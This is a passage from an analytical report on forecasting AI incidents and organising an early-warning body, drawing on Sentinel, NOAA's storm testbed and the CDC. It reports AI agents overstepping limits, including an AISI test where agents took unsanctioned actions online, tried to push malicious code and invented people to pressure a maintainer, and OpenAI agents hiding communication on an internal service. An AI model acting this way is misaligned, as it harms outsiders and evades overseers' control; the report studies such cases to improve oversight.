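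### Combining several forecasters

The 34% is one analyst's estimate, which she rounds to 35%. Four colleagues make their own estimates before they see hers, because people who have heard a number tend to stay close to it.

| Forecaster | First estimate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| A (the analyst) | 35% | 35% |
| B | 5% | 15% |
| C | 30% | 30% |
| D | 40% | 40% |
| E | 60% | 60% |
| Simple average | 34% | 36% |
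| Geometric mean of odds | 29% | 35% |

The unit calculates the bottom row by turning each estimate into odds, multiplying the five together, taking the fifth root and turning the result back into a probability. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters with a very strong tournament record, used this method for large risks that called for subjective judgement, when enough of its members had answered. Where one good model existed, the group used that model's estimate instead. It estimated a 23% chance that war will kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years.

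The geometric mean gives a lot of weight to anyone who is nearly certain, which is why B's 5% pulled the group down to 29%. That is useful if B knows something the others don't, but B had taken "government body" to mean only national agencies, and moved to 15% once someone explained the term. No formula would have revealed the mistake, so it makes sense to discuss outliers before averaging the forecasts.

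A prediction market, where people bet money on outcomes, combines their estimates through its price. In *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, Nuño Sempere, who co-founded both Samotsvety and the warning organisation Sentinel, floats the idea of 100 questions about AI on the betting site Polymarket, each with a million dollars of liquidity. One reader objected that nobody sensible bets on a catastrophe that would stop them collecting. This objection is much stronger for human extinction than for smaller incidents, such as a break-in at a tax office, because bettors could still collect after those. The worry with smaller incidents is that a market would give a developer's staff a way to profit from an incident they ought to report.

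### Publishing and updating

If the unit publishes a forecast, the entry might read "35% (individual forecasts from 15% to 60%)", followed by the question, the main reasons, and what would change the forecasters' minds. The range shows how far the forecasters disagree and is not a margin of error. If they have all missed the same thing, the range will be narrow and falsely reassuring.

By mid-February, half the quarter has passed and nobody has reported a breach. But breaches come to light slowly, so one may already have happened. If only half of the breaches from the first six weeks would be public by now, the forecast should be 28%. If we could be sure that nothing had happened, it should fall to 19%, the chance of a breach in the remaining half. Unlike a weather forecaster, who knows by lunchtime whether the morning was dry, an AI forecaster can go months without knowing what has already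 happened.

### Slow teams and fast teams

The steps above run at very different speeds, so different teams could handle them. In 2022 Zhang outlined an early-warning forecasting centre with slow "cold" teams, signal teams and fast "hot" teams. In an AI body, the cold team could spend weeks on wording and base rates, the signal team could read what comes in, and the hot team could revise the probabilities within hours during an incident. The hot team would then have base rates ready instead of having to work them out under pressure.

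This argument does not demonstrate that the centre would be useful, and Zhang listed red-teaming the vision (deliberately looking for its faults) among the work still to do. Part of the case is that top forecasters may be much better than researchers on some questions, and that their time usually costs less. The evidence that top forecasters are better in general is weaker than its reputation suggests. Sempere (2022), in *Forecasting Newsletter*, reported a review that found most past studies had not made like-for-like comparisons. The well-known claim that superforecasters (people with the best tournament records) were 30% better than intelligence analysts turned out to be unjustified.

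### How Sentinel does it

Sentinel is the closest thing to a working trial. It watches for global catastrophes of every kind, including those from AI. Its founders recommend Zhang's proposal as background reading in *Sentinel Funding Memo* (Sempere and Sur, 2024).

Each week Sentinel's software goes through millions of news items, between 20,000 and 40,000 Reddit forums and hundreds of Twitter accounts, according to Sempere. Language models make a first selection. The founders, writing in *Sentinel* under their forum names, rai and NunoSempere (2025), explain that for Reddit a cheap model does the initial pass and a more expensive one looks only at what is left. Five part-time forecasters then discuss the results and attach probabilities. They include specialists in biological and geopolitical risk and an AI policy researcher. The group is split about equally between left and right, which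 the founders think makes its warnings more credible.

Sentinel publishes a weekly brief with an overall status. In one brief, it explained that "green" meant it saw no signals of catastrophe in the short term. The forecasters also made a typically small update in that brief, lowering their probability that Israel and Hamas would still be fighting at the end of the year from 64% to 62%. Sentinel originally planned to alert a reserve team of emergency responders, and then the public, if the forecasters judged a risk high enough, but it had scaled back its response work by late 2025.

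The forecasters applied the method to AI in the brief of 20 April 2026. Anthropic had recently restricted a model called Claude Mythos to large technology and security firms because it considered the model too dangerous to release. With this and other developments in mind, the forecasters estimated a 14% chance (range 5% to 25%) that a cyberattack or campaign would cause more than $15 billion in damage within a year (Sempere, 2026, *Sentinel Global Risks Watch*). They cited three email worms of the early 2000s as attacks on that scale.

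If those were the only three in about 25 years, the base rate would be roughly 11% a year, and 14% would be slightly higher. But a forecaster who looked only at the past two decades would start near zero, and would need to believe that AI had greatly increased the risk to reach 14%. As in the invented example, the base rate depends on the period chosen. Estimates of cyber damage also vary a lot, so a question like this needs to name the source that will settle it.

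A week earlier, the brief had carried a correction because Sentinel had printed the forecasters' median date for "superintelligence" as 2039 instead of 2031. Sentinel deserves credit for admitting the error, but a body whose numbers might lead to the closure of a government website would want a second person to check them before publication.

Sempere and Sur point out that the team correctly anticipated the World Health Organization's declaration of an mpox emergency in 2024, but that is only one success. Sentinel publishes an accuracy score, but rai and NunoSempere concede that there is no clear benchmark for it, because nobody selects the questions for difficulty.

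### Predicting the number of recorded incidents

Another approach is to forecast totals instead of answering individual questions. A statistical model built at a forecasting hackathon does this for the AI Incident Database. It fits the yearly counts with a Poisson regression, a standard method for counting events, in which the expected number can grow by a constant factor each year. The growth rate can change in 2021, when recorded incidents began to climb, and recent years get more weight. A second model divides each total among seven kinds of risk. Simulation, which usually means thousands of randomised runs, then turns the two models' output into a range.

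To test the model, its builders trained it on earlier years and had it predict the next one.

| Year | Predicted | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 91 | 98 |
| 2023 | 120 | 149 |
| 2024 | 204 | 215 |

The model's forecasts missed by about 16 incidents on average, compared with 26 for a crude rule that scaled the average of the past three years by recent growth. The model had the smaller average error only because it was closer in 2024, when incidents jumped. The crude rule was closer in both 2022 and 2023. The model's 90% ranges contained all three results, but this shows little about their reliability, because the builders had widened them until they did.

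The model's median forecast for 2030 is 1,902 recorded incidents, with a 90% range of about 1,250 to 2,500. The builders describe this range as 6 to 11 times the present number, using the 2024 count of 215 as the baseline. The range is about 4 to 8 times the model's 2025 median of 302.

The incident count is a weak target for warning. Changes in detection distort it, and the forecast's builders note that one person compiled half of the reports. They also assume that growth never levels off. A bigger problem is that the count gives every incident equal weight, so the attack on Hugging Face and a fake video of a minor politician would each add one. A security manager can't use a forecast of 628 incidents in 2027 to decide what to do next. The forecast is more useful for deciding how many people the archive needs to hire.

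### How far ahead anyone can see

The body has good reason to ask about the next quarter rather than 2035, because forecasters acknowledge that their skill declines quickly over longer periods. Sempere suggests that good forecasting in geopolitics may reach a few years ahead and that the limit might be much shorter in AI, because factors nobody has considered accumulate and eventually one of them is decisive. Zhang did not know how to get much better at long-range forecasting, or how to tell efficiently whether a method was helping.

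What actually happens may also be missing from the list of possibilities. Sempere was surprised when the Wagner group's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, marched on Moscow in 2023, and surprised again when he turned back. Sempere thinks the details of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, would have been just as hard to foresee. Forecasts can also change the threat, because if everyone expects biological weapons and defends against them, attackers may pick something else. He therefore advises being able to respond quickly to an emergency that no one has seen before, rather than relying on a list of named threats.

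A unit can estimate how much risk its list of routes to harm leaves out. Suppose the list has only two routes, and the unit's forecasters give a 4% chance to serious harm next year from AI-assisted hacking and 2% to serious harm from AI-assisted biology. The chance of serious harm by either route is then at most 6%. If the same forecasters give a 9% chance to serious harm from AI by any route that year, at least three percentage points come from routes that are not on the list, and someone should spend part of the week looking for them.

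### When a model helps to forecast models

At Sentinel, AI systems do the reading and people set the probabilities. The forecasters are willing to give software more of the work. rai and NunoSempere describe a plan to build the team's skills into software, so that team members spend less time scrolling and more time deciding what the software should watch.

A model could also set the probabilities, and it could answer hundreds of questions overnight. Before trusting it, the unit would need a record of its accuracy on questions that were still open when it answered them. Questions that have already been resolved are an unreliable test because the answers may be in the model's training data. For rare incidents, that record will take years to build, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model several times.

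The unit would also face a conflict of interest that weather forecasters don't have if it used one developer's model to sort reports, some of which concerned that developer's agents. The developer would prefer those reports to rank low. The model might rank them low even if the developer didn't intend it, for instance because its training led it to treat the same behaviour as ordinary. If OpenAI is right to call its agents' behaviour in July misaligned, a body should at least consider that a related model might play down the evidence. Checking for this takes little effort, so it is worth doing even if nobody believes it is happening.

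To check whether a model that screens reports favours its own developer, the unit can plant 50 known cases in the feed, 25 about that developer's agents and 25 about a competitor's. If the model forwards 24 of the competitor's cases but only 17 of its developer's, the unit should stop using it for that job. Having models from two companies read the same reports also helps, although models trained on similar text may miss the same cases. A person should still read a random sample of the reports the models discarded.

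Confidentiality is a more ordinary and perhaps more pressing problem. An analyst who pastes a whistleblower's account into a commercial chatbot sends it to an AI company, possibly the whistleblower's employer. The unit needs a model that runs on its own machines for such material, even if a better one is available elsewhere.

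## Whether forecasting should sit with research or apart from it

In the worked example, the forecasting unit had to guess how often a failed break-in comes before a successful one. Someone who had spent the spring testing AI agents on hacking could probably have guessed better. That is a good reason to put forecasters in the same organisation as researchers, who test AI models, study why agents behave as they do and develop forecasting methods. There are also good reasons to keep them apart.

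### What forecasters gain from researchers

A test score means little to someone who does not know how the test works. An agent that solves 80% of a set of hacking problems may have had one try at each or a hundred, and the network it attacked may or may not have had people defending it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts. It reports that testers mostly want results that others can repeat and compare between models, while anyone estimating risk needs to know how an agent does over many steps against opponents who adapt. For lack of a better test, experts use their own judgement to estimate this.

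Forecasters who work alongside testers can ask for tests that would improve their forecasts. For example, to forecast whether an agent will get into a government system by the end of March, they would want to know how often agents give up after first being refused access. Testers could measure this, but might never think to unless somebody asked.

Even a stand-alone forecasting centre depends on outside research for its most important questions, and has to wait for that research. Zhang's *Early-warning Forecasting Center* (2022) describes a private organisation of 50 to 1,000 people, most of whom would build data systems, follow the news or write questions rather than forecast. Zhang could already suggest which signs of a pandemic its forecasters should watch, but conceded that nobody yet knew the clearest early signs for AI, and hoped that researchers would work them out while the centre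 grew.

### What they lose

Suppose a researcher has argued in print for years that agents break rules only when a task is impossible. If a report then describes an agent breaking rules on an easy task, she has a motive to call it a fluke, and she may sincerely believe that it is. A forecaster with no paper to defend can quickly revise an estimate. Forecasters also have reputations to protect, but theirs depend on how well their forecasts match events.

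Forecasting and research also need the same people's time. During an incident, everybody who understands the model has to help, so a study due in the spring slips to the summer. If incidents come every month, nobody finishes the study. In a quiet year, staff who are promoted for publishing can come to see the duty rota as a nuisance and let the weekly forecasts fall out of date.

If the same body invents a forecasting method, uses it and reports how well it did, outsiders have only its word for the results. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe saw a similar conflict of interest in AI auditing, and thought that an organisation should not sell services to a developer and later audit it. One remedy on their paper's research agenda is to assign evaluators at random, so that nobody can choose a friendly one.

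### How a storm forecast gets from trial to desk

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) has separate offices for forecasting and research. Its National Weather Service issues forecasts and warnings, while its Office of Oceanic and Atmospheric Research does much of the science. In Norman, Oklahoma, however, the research office's National Severe Storms Laboratory shares a building with the Weather Service's local forecast office and its Storm Prediction Center, which covers the whole country.

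The Hazardous Weather Testbed, where researchers and forecasters try out new tools together, lies between the two forecast offices' operations areas. According to NOAA, the directors of the laboratory and both forecast offices make up the testbed's board, so neither researchers nor forecasters run it alone. NSSL's *NOAA Hazardous Weather Testbed* traces the cooperation to the 1980s, and the cooperation picked up again in the mid-1990s when the Storm Prediction Center moved from Kansas City into the laboratory's building.

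The Warn-on-Forecast System is an example of a method moving through this arrangement. It runs a set of slightly different simulations of the same weather, and the spread of results gives forecasters probabilities for a particular storm. It is meant to fill the gap between a watch, which means conditions favour severe weather over a wide area, and a warning, which means a dangerous storm has formed or is about to.

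| Year | Stage |
|---|---|
| 2009 | NSSL begins to develop the system |
| 2017 | experimental use begins at the two forecast offices in Norman |
| following years | annual trials in the testbed, then real-time use at other national centres and dozens of local offices |
| 2025 | the Weather Service starts a two-year demonstration and begins to write the requirements for full operation |

The demonstration came 16 years after development of the system began. NSSL's *Innovation and Collaboration* (2023) credits the testbed with shortening the time that tools take to reach forecasters, and compares the process to beta testing a video game. That may well be true, but nobody can observe how long the tools would have taken in Norman without the testbed. Calhoun's *The Experimental Warning Program of NOAA's Hazardous Weather Testbed* (2021) is more cautious, and lists faster adoption as one of the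 hypotheses on which NOAA founded the testbed's warning programme.

Forecasters leave their own offices for a while to work simulated shifts in the testbed, issuing practice warnings with the new tool. Some shifts use live storms and others replay old ones. In a "data-denial" experiment, the researchers withhold a source of information to see how much difference it makes. The researchers therefore find out early if a new display would be useless on a night shift. More than 400 Weather Service forecasters have taken part in the warning programme, along with 60 emergency managers and 30 broadcast meteorologists.

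It also matters that the National Severe Storms Laboratory (NSSL), which built the system, handed over the demonstration. Kain, Burke and colleagues explain in *NWS Launches Warn-on-Forecast System Demonstration Project* that the Weather Service's own science and technology office leads it. NSSL's *2025 In a Flash* reports that forecasters used the system in March 2025 to alert responders in Carter County, Missouri, more than two hours before a strong tornado, "potentially saving dozens of lives". That is the developers' account of one storm, whereas two years of use by forecasters who did not build the system will also include days when it was wrong.

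An AI body could run the data-denial experiment almost unchanged. It might collect 40 old cases, including the OpenAI agents that used an internal service as a message board, remove the names, and ask two groups of forecasters for the chance of an outside break-in within 60 days. One group would see only the incident reports, while the other would also see test results for the same models. If the second group's forecasts were no better, the body could stop negotiating for secret test results.

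It would have trouble finding the 40 cases, though. Oklahoma has new storms every spring, and the government owns the radars that record them. AI developers own most of the records that a testbed would replay, and forecasters would recognise a famous case even with the names removed. AI incidents, unlike storms, can also change when a laboratory releases a new version of its model.

### The attempt to abolish the research office

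In 2025 the Trump administration proposed to eliminate NOAA's research office. Some programmes would have moved to the Weather Service and the agency's ocean service, and the rest would have ended. Eos reported that, under the budget document of 30 June, the agency would have stopped its research on tornadoes, severe storms and climate.

Congress mostly refused. The Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2026 Budget Request and Appropriations* (2026) explains that the law passed in January 2026 kept the research office but moved some of its programmes to the Weather Service, as the administration had asked. The research office received nearly 10% less than its estimated funding for the previous year, and the Weather Service 8% more.

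The administration proposed abolishing the office again for 2027, this time promising to "align research closer to operations". The Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2027 Budget Request and Appropriations* (2026) describes a House committee's plan to keep the office, with 2% less money and an instruction not to close its laboratories. *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents* (Gerard, 2026) reports that a Senate draft bill in November also rejected abolition. Gerard, who used to work at the Norman laboratory, adds that the bill, if passed, would give NOAA nine months to write a strategic plan for this kind of probabilistic storm guidance.

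The administration's stated reason is the standard argument for joining research to forecasting, but its plan also included closing laboratories. Anyone designing an AI body should therefore ask what would happen to the research budget in any proposed merger. A government can cut a separate research office by removing a single budget line, but Congress could also see that line, debate it and restore it. Research inside a forecasting service might survive the same year and then lose a few posts at a time, without a vote.

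### One warning officer, or every analyst

From 1979 to 2011, American intelligence had a National Intelligence Officer for Warning, a senior official whose job was to look for dangers that others had missed or played down. The competing view was that every analyst should warn about their own subject, and it was largely accepted by the time the post ended.

John Gentry and Joseph Gordon, in *Strategic Warning Intelligence* (2019), favour using warning specialists. An analyst who covers one country spends most days explaining recent events, and usually has a settled view of what its leaders want. Warning requires different habits, such as listing the steps an attack would require and checking how many have already happened. It also takes time, which daily reporting uses up. In July 1990 the warning officer, Charles Allen, judged that Iraq would probably attack Kuwait. Many others in Washington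 thought Saddam Hussein was bluffing, but Iraq invaded on 2 August.

The argument against a separate warning office is that a warning officer knows less about Iraq than the Iraq analysts do and gets most of his information from them. The analysts may also worry less about warning once it is somebody else's job. Richard Betts, in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), doubted that reorganisation could do much to prevent surprise, because leaders often receive a warning and fail to act on it. He also thought people soon learn to ignore a devil's advocate who objects routinely. They could easily come to ignore a warning office for the same reason.

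In *Warning Dilemmas* (1983), Betts described how experts are usually right because they expect governments to behave as they have before, and governments usually do. The same expectation misleads experts on the rare occasions when a government does something new, which are the occasions that matter for warning.

AI experts have a shorter past to rely on than experts on foreign countries do. A country's foreign policy may hold steady for 20 years, whereas a developer replaces its best model within months, so knowledge of what a model never does soon goes out of date. The facts about AI are also easier to get in principle than a foreign army's secret plans, because a developer can open its own logs.

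Much like the ordinary analyst, the on-call staff who let OpenAI's test continue on 27 June had an alert in front of them and another job to do. Somebody with no stake in the test schedule might have asked what else the agents had been doing since May, but they would have needed the on-call staff's knowledge to understand the answer. It makes sense to require every tester to report oddities and to give a small separate desk the job of looking for connections between them.

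### The CDC does both jobs

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) combined forecasting with research. Its Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics, which opened in 2022, produces forecasts for health officials and also funds new methods, many of them from universities. A modeller there can learn what a state health department needs and change the model within the same week.

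This could leave the centre evaluating its own work. American epidemic forecasting limits that problem by having many teams submit forecasts of the same numbers in the same format, so anyone can compare them. Estee Cramer and colleagues compared forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in *Evaluation of Individual and Ensemble Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality in the United States* (2022) and found that a combined forecast was more consistently accurate than the individual teams' models.

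An AI body could likewise publish its questions, invite outside groups to answer them, and print its own forecast in the same table as theirs. It would learn more slowly from the results, because the quarterly question about break-ins takes much longer to settle than an epidemic forecast. Hospitals and health departments produce new figures every week or so, which exposes a bad epidemic model within a season.

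### Experts or trained generalists

The choice depends partly on who makes better forecasts. If researchers do, separating them from the forecasting desk wastes their talent. If generalists with a good tournament record do, the desk needs researchers mainly for advice.

The most relevant evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in such comparisons. *About FRI* lists panels of experts and skilled forecasters on AI progress, bioweapons and nuclear risk among the institute's work. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters made forecasts, then spent months trying, mostly without success, to change one another's minds. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

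Nobody can score those answers yet, but the tournament also asked about nearer dates. The institute scored the nearer-term forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) and found no clear overall difference in accuracy between the experts and the superforecasters. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. This happened in July 2025. Across four questions about AI progress, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%.

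The experts did better on AI, but on only four questions, all about how quickly language models would improve. Anybody who expected rapid progress would have done well on all four, so the questions in effect tested a single belief. The result is little evidence of who would better forecast a break-in, where the answer also depends on how developers run their tests and how soon victims report it.

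The institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts, but in 2026 it judged from recent benchmark results that the panel's median member was still substantially underestimating progress. An early-warning body would want to know about such underestimates, because they lead to warnings that come late or not at all.

Jackson and colleagues leave the general question open. Some of their workshop participants thought that well-calibrated generalists could compete with specialists on certain estimates. Others doubted this for highly technical questions, such as how much a given model helps an attacker with one step of a cyberattack. People who know both a field like cybersecurity and the current state of AI can answer such questions best, but there are very few of them.

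A body can run this experiment itself, with almost no extra work, by recording the two groups' forecasts separately before it combines them. Suppose the researchers give a 40% chance of a break-in and the generalists 20%. The body can reasonably publish 30%, but if it keeps only that figure, it will never find out which group to trust on that sort of question, or notice if the researchers are always higher than the generalists by about the same amount.

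### When the testers cause the incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is probably AI's closest equivalent to the Norman laboratory. It is a government body that researches AI risks, tests new models before public release, and publishes a *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It was also the source of an incident in July 2026.

AISI was comparing two simulated networks on which it tests hacking ability. It ran one challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

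The agents had been active since 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped every run within an hour. AISI told GitHub, which hosts the software project, before publishing its account, and the two worked together to notify the users the agents had contacted. AISI published the account on 4 August, one week after the discovery, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. The account included AISI's own mistakes.

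AISI reported that it had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' safety filters to see what the models could do at their most capable. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the intended limits. In others, agents misbehaved even though the prompt was sound. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it did not monitor the test as it ran. It had accepted the risk of an open connection with earlier models and concedes that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

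AISI's agents began their activity four days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The cases differ, since AISI's agents had permission to use the internet and never broke out of their sandbox. Still, a forecaster working alongside the researchers, whose job was to ask what the Hugging Face news implied for other people's tests, would have had a fair chance of spotting the resemblance. But the forecaster would then have had to tell colleagues to halt their work, which is difficult if they all report to the same manager.

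The case also shows how much forecasters need inside knowledge to interpret a number. One run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced two of the 19 actions, and runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 produced the other 17. An outsider might start from the overall rate of ten runs in 122, or 8%, which doesn't show this split.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
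| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

Even 21% is an unreliable base rate. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, which left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the nine runs were not independent. None of these figures applies to the products the public uses, which come with the filters on. The people who ran the test know all this immediately, while a separate body would have to work it out from the published report a week later.

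That separate body would also have depended on the institute to publish. AISI behaved well here, but a less confident institution might have described the episode as a "configuration issue" in an annual review. The institute plans an independent review by METR, and the two are still discussing its scope. The scope matters a good deal, as the one-week limit on the Hugging Face review showed.

A less visible conflict concerns access to models. AISI can test models with their filters off because Anthropic and OpenAI trust it as a partner. If forecasters inside the institute issued a warning that embarrassed one of those companies, the company might take longer to give AISI's testers its next model. Nothing in AISI's account suggests that this has happened, but the forecasters and their readers would know that it could.

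### An IPCC for AI risk

Another option is a body that assesses other people's testing and modelling but does none of its own. The usual example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which brings together independently developed climate models and gives governments a single account of what they show. The experts Jackson and colleagues consulted saw the appeal of a similar body for AI.

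A forecasting body separate from research would have no theory of its own to defend and no tests of its own that could go wrong. It could also compare models that rest on different assumptions. If the models give similar estimates of a risk, the estimate deserves more confidence, and if they diverge, the assessors can find the assumption responsible. Two groups may disagree about the size of a risk but agree on what would reduce it most, which is often all a government needs to know.

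Jackson and colleagues point out that working by consensus has exposed the IPCC to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates, and that its reports have historically understated how fast the climate would change, relative to the upper range of the projections. An AI panel would face the same pressure from governments, and developers would have strong commercial reasons to add to it.

Requiring a panel to agree can make its forecast less informative. In an invented example, five groups estimate the chance of a serious AI-assisted cyberattack next year at 4%, 8%, 10%, 15% and 40%. The median is 10%, but if the panel may publish only what all five accept, it will probably write "at least 4%". That is true, but it hides that one group thinks the chance is ten times as high. A report giving all five numbers, with the reasons for each, would be much more useful and easier for members to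 sign.

Speed is the other limitation. The IPCC takes years over a major assessment, which suits a problem that develops over decades. An AI panel that took even a quarter as long would still be describing AI models that nobody used any more. It would also need several independent risk models to assess, and five groups that all start from the same incident archive and test results are barely independent. Participants in the workshop thought that both risk modelling and AI testing had too few resources to keep up with new risks.

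A panel of this kind could do slow work well, such as reviewing base rates once a year and comparing the methods behind them, but it could not revise a forecast over the weekend if an agent escaped on a Friday.

### Four arrangements compared

The table rates four ways to organise forecasting and research. The ratings are judgements based on the cases above, because nobody has tried all four on the same problem.

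| Arrangement | Speed | Expertise | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | fastest in a small incident; in a large one, the research stops | deep, but researchers may outnumber generalists | weak: staff mark their own methods and report their own accidents | lowest |
| Two units in one body | fast, if forecasters can read test results without asking | deep, with room for both kinds of forecaster | moderate: one director can overrule both units | slightly higher |
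| Separate bodies with a shared testbed | fast where an agreement covers the data, slow where it does not | good, as long as people keep visiting | strong, if the forecasters have their own budget and can publish freely | high: two managements and a testbed |
| Separate bodies | slowest: forecasters wait for publication | forecasters lose touch with the models | strong on paper, but the research body decides what they see | high, and higher still if both run tests |

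Complete separation is a poor option. It protects forecasters from the researchers' theories but also cuts them off from the researchers' evidence, and in AI much of that evidence never becomes public. A single unit is tempting for a new body with a dozen staff, which may not have enough people for anything else. Staffing one desk day and night takes 168 hours a week, or nearly five people working 35 hours each, without allowing for sick leave. Two organisations that each kept such a desk would need ten people.

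The middle two arrangements are closer in merit, and the choice between them depends on what already exists. Britain has a research institute with access to unreleased models, and events in July showed that the institute's tests can cause incidents. A small separate forecasting body with desks in the institute's building would suit Britain better than a forecasting unit under the institute's director. The two bodies would need a written agreement that lets the forecasters see test results and the institute's incident records on the day they appear, and publish without the institute's approval. Researchers and forecasters could swap places for a few weeks each year, as Norman's visitors do. Only one of the bodies would need to staff a desk overnight.

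A country without such an institute would probably do better with two units in one body, because it would struggle to staff two bodies. The forecasting unit should then have its own head and budget line, and someone outside should score its forecasts. Forecasters should also keep forecasting during an incident, but this would be the hardest rule to follow. When an AI agent is out of control and there are too few testers, a director will want to reassign the forecasters, even though others need forecasts most at that point.

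## When to issue a warning and who decides

Once the forecasters have a probability, somebody has to decide whether it is high enough to justify a warning. That depends on what a precaution costs and how much damage it prevents, so a forecast of 2% may be high enough in one case while 30% is too low in another.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a precaution costs *C* and prevents a loss *L* if a certain event happens. If the event has probability *q*, people who don't take the precaution lose *qL* on average. The precaution is therefore cheaper on average when *C* is less than *qL*, that is, when *q* is greater than *C/L*. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces this way of thinking about weather forecasts to the early twentieth century.

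Suppose a group of banks could cut its payment systems off from the internet for a weekend, at a cost of $20 million. If AI agents attacked that weekend, this would prevent a loss of $1 billion. *C/L* is 20 ÷ 1,000, or 2%, so the banks should act when the chance of an attack is above 2%.

Suppose a calibrated body warns the banks 100 times, each time forecasting a 2% chance of an attack. About two attacks follow, and about 98 of the warnings are false alarms. The precautions cost $2 billion in total and prevent $2 billion of losses, so the banks break even. If each forecast were 5% instead, about 95 warnings would still be false alarms, but the same $2 billion of precautions would prevent $5 billion of losses.

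The threshold rises if the precaution works only partly. If cutting the connection prevented half the loss, the banks should wait until the probability reaches 4%. Richardson also points out that the rule assumes people care only about their average expense over many decisions. A firm that would go bankrupt from a single loss should act at a lower probability.

Estimating *L* is the hardest part. Economou, Stephenson and colleagues argue in *A decision theoretic approach for issuing natural hazard warnings* that an agency that can't quantify losses has no right to issue warnings. That seems too strict for AI, where nobody has much of a record to work from. A rough range is often enough. If the banks' loss could be between $500 million and $2 billion, their threshold is between 1% and 4%, so a forecast of 10% justifies a warning across that whole range.

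### One alarm cannot suit everyone

Richardson lists studies that measured *C/L* for real decisions. The ratio was 3% for farmers drying raisins, between 1% and 12% for airlines deciding how much fuel to load, and 12.5% for councils gritting winter roads. It would probably vary at least as much among recipients of AI warnings. The figures below are invented.

| Recipient | Precaution | Cost | Loss prevented | Acts above |
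|---|---|---|---|---|
| University laboratory | replaces its access keys | $5,000 | $1 million | 0.5% |
| Group of banks | cuts off payment systems for a weekend | $20 million | $1 billion | 2% |
| Software-sharing site | stops uploads for a day | $3 million | $30 million | 10% |
| Statistics agency | takes its portal offline for a month | $200,000 | $500,000 | 40% |

At a forecast of 5%, the laboratory and the banks should act and the other two should carry on. If the body sounded a single alarm for everyone at 2%, the software site would often close when closing wasn't worthwhile, and if it waited until 10%, the banks would get no warning at 5%. Richardson found the same problem with rain forecasts five days ahead. A yes-or-no forecast had no value for users whose *C/L* was below 0.2 or above 0.6. Probabilities helped a much wider range of users because each could apply their own threshold.

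The organisation that pays for a precaution may also not be the one that suffers the loss. Suppose a developer could pause a risky test for $20 million, and a break-in would cost other people $1 billion, of which the developer expects to bear $100 million through compensation and lost business. Pausing is worthwhile for the developer only if the chance of a break-in is above 20%, although it is worthwhile for everyone together once the chance is above 2%. At 10%, an honest and well-informed developer would continue the test. The federal practices of October 2026 leave the decision to start or resume a training run or test to the developer's leadership, according to National Law Review. That is a good reason for somebody else to decide whether to warn outsiders.

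### Misses and false alarms

The next table shows an invented record for the banks over 1,000 weeks, during which agents attacked 20 times. Protecting themselves every week would have cost the banks $20 billion, the same as never protecting themselves.

| When the body warns | Attacks warned of | Attacks missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day ahead, above 20% | 12 | 8 | 10 | $8.4 billion |
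| One day ahead, above 2% | 17 | 3 | 60 | $4.5 billion |
| One month ahead, above 20% | 7 | 13 | 20 | $13.5 billion |
| One month ahead, above 2% | 13 | 7 | 150 | $10.3 billion |

Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false alarms. A longer lead time usually increases both misses and false alarms, because forecasts become less accurate further ahead. In one test of European forecasts of unusual pressure patterns, Richardson found no skill beyond the eighth day, as measured by a common score.

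A less accurate warning can still be better if it gives people time to do more. If the banks could prevent only half the loss with a day's notice, the one-day warnings above 2% would cost them $13.0 billion. The one-month warnings would then cost less, even with 150 false alarms.

An AI warning body will have to tolerate either false alarms or missed incidents. Jordan, Chen and colleagues (2011) explain in *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* that if an event's probability is always low, the rate of at least one of these errors will be high whatever rule the forecaster uses. False alarms may also make people less willing to respond to later warnings, which would add to the harm each one does.

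### Fixed triggers and judgement

A fixed trigger is a rule written in advance that links an observation or a probability to an action. For example, if an agent under test reaches the open internet without permission, the developer stops the test and tells the early-warning body within an hour. The people who write the rule don't know whose test it will stop, so they have little reason to be lenient. In a crisis, the duty officer doesn't have to persuade a manager to act, because the manager agreed to the rule months earlier.

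*From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) describes a plan in which AI companies would set triggers, such as unusual patterns of use, then grade their response by impact and urgency. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* suggests using triggers for funding too, with donors promising money that becomes available when a trusted forecast reaches 5%, 50% or 75%. Donors who think the threat is imaginary can still make this promise, since they don't expect ever to pay.

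A trigger for unauthorised internet access would have stopped OpenAI's tests in late May 2026, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But triggers catch only the dangers that the people who wrote them thought of, and it is unlikely that anyone would have written one for the agents' message board, which the same team also noticed.

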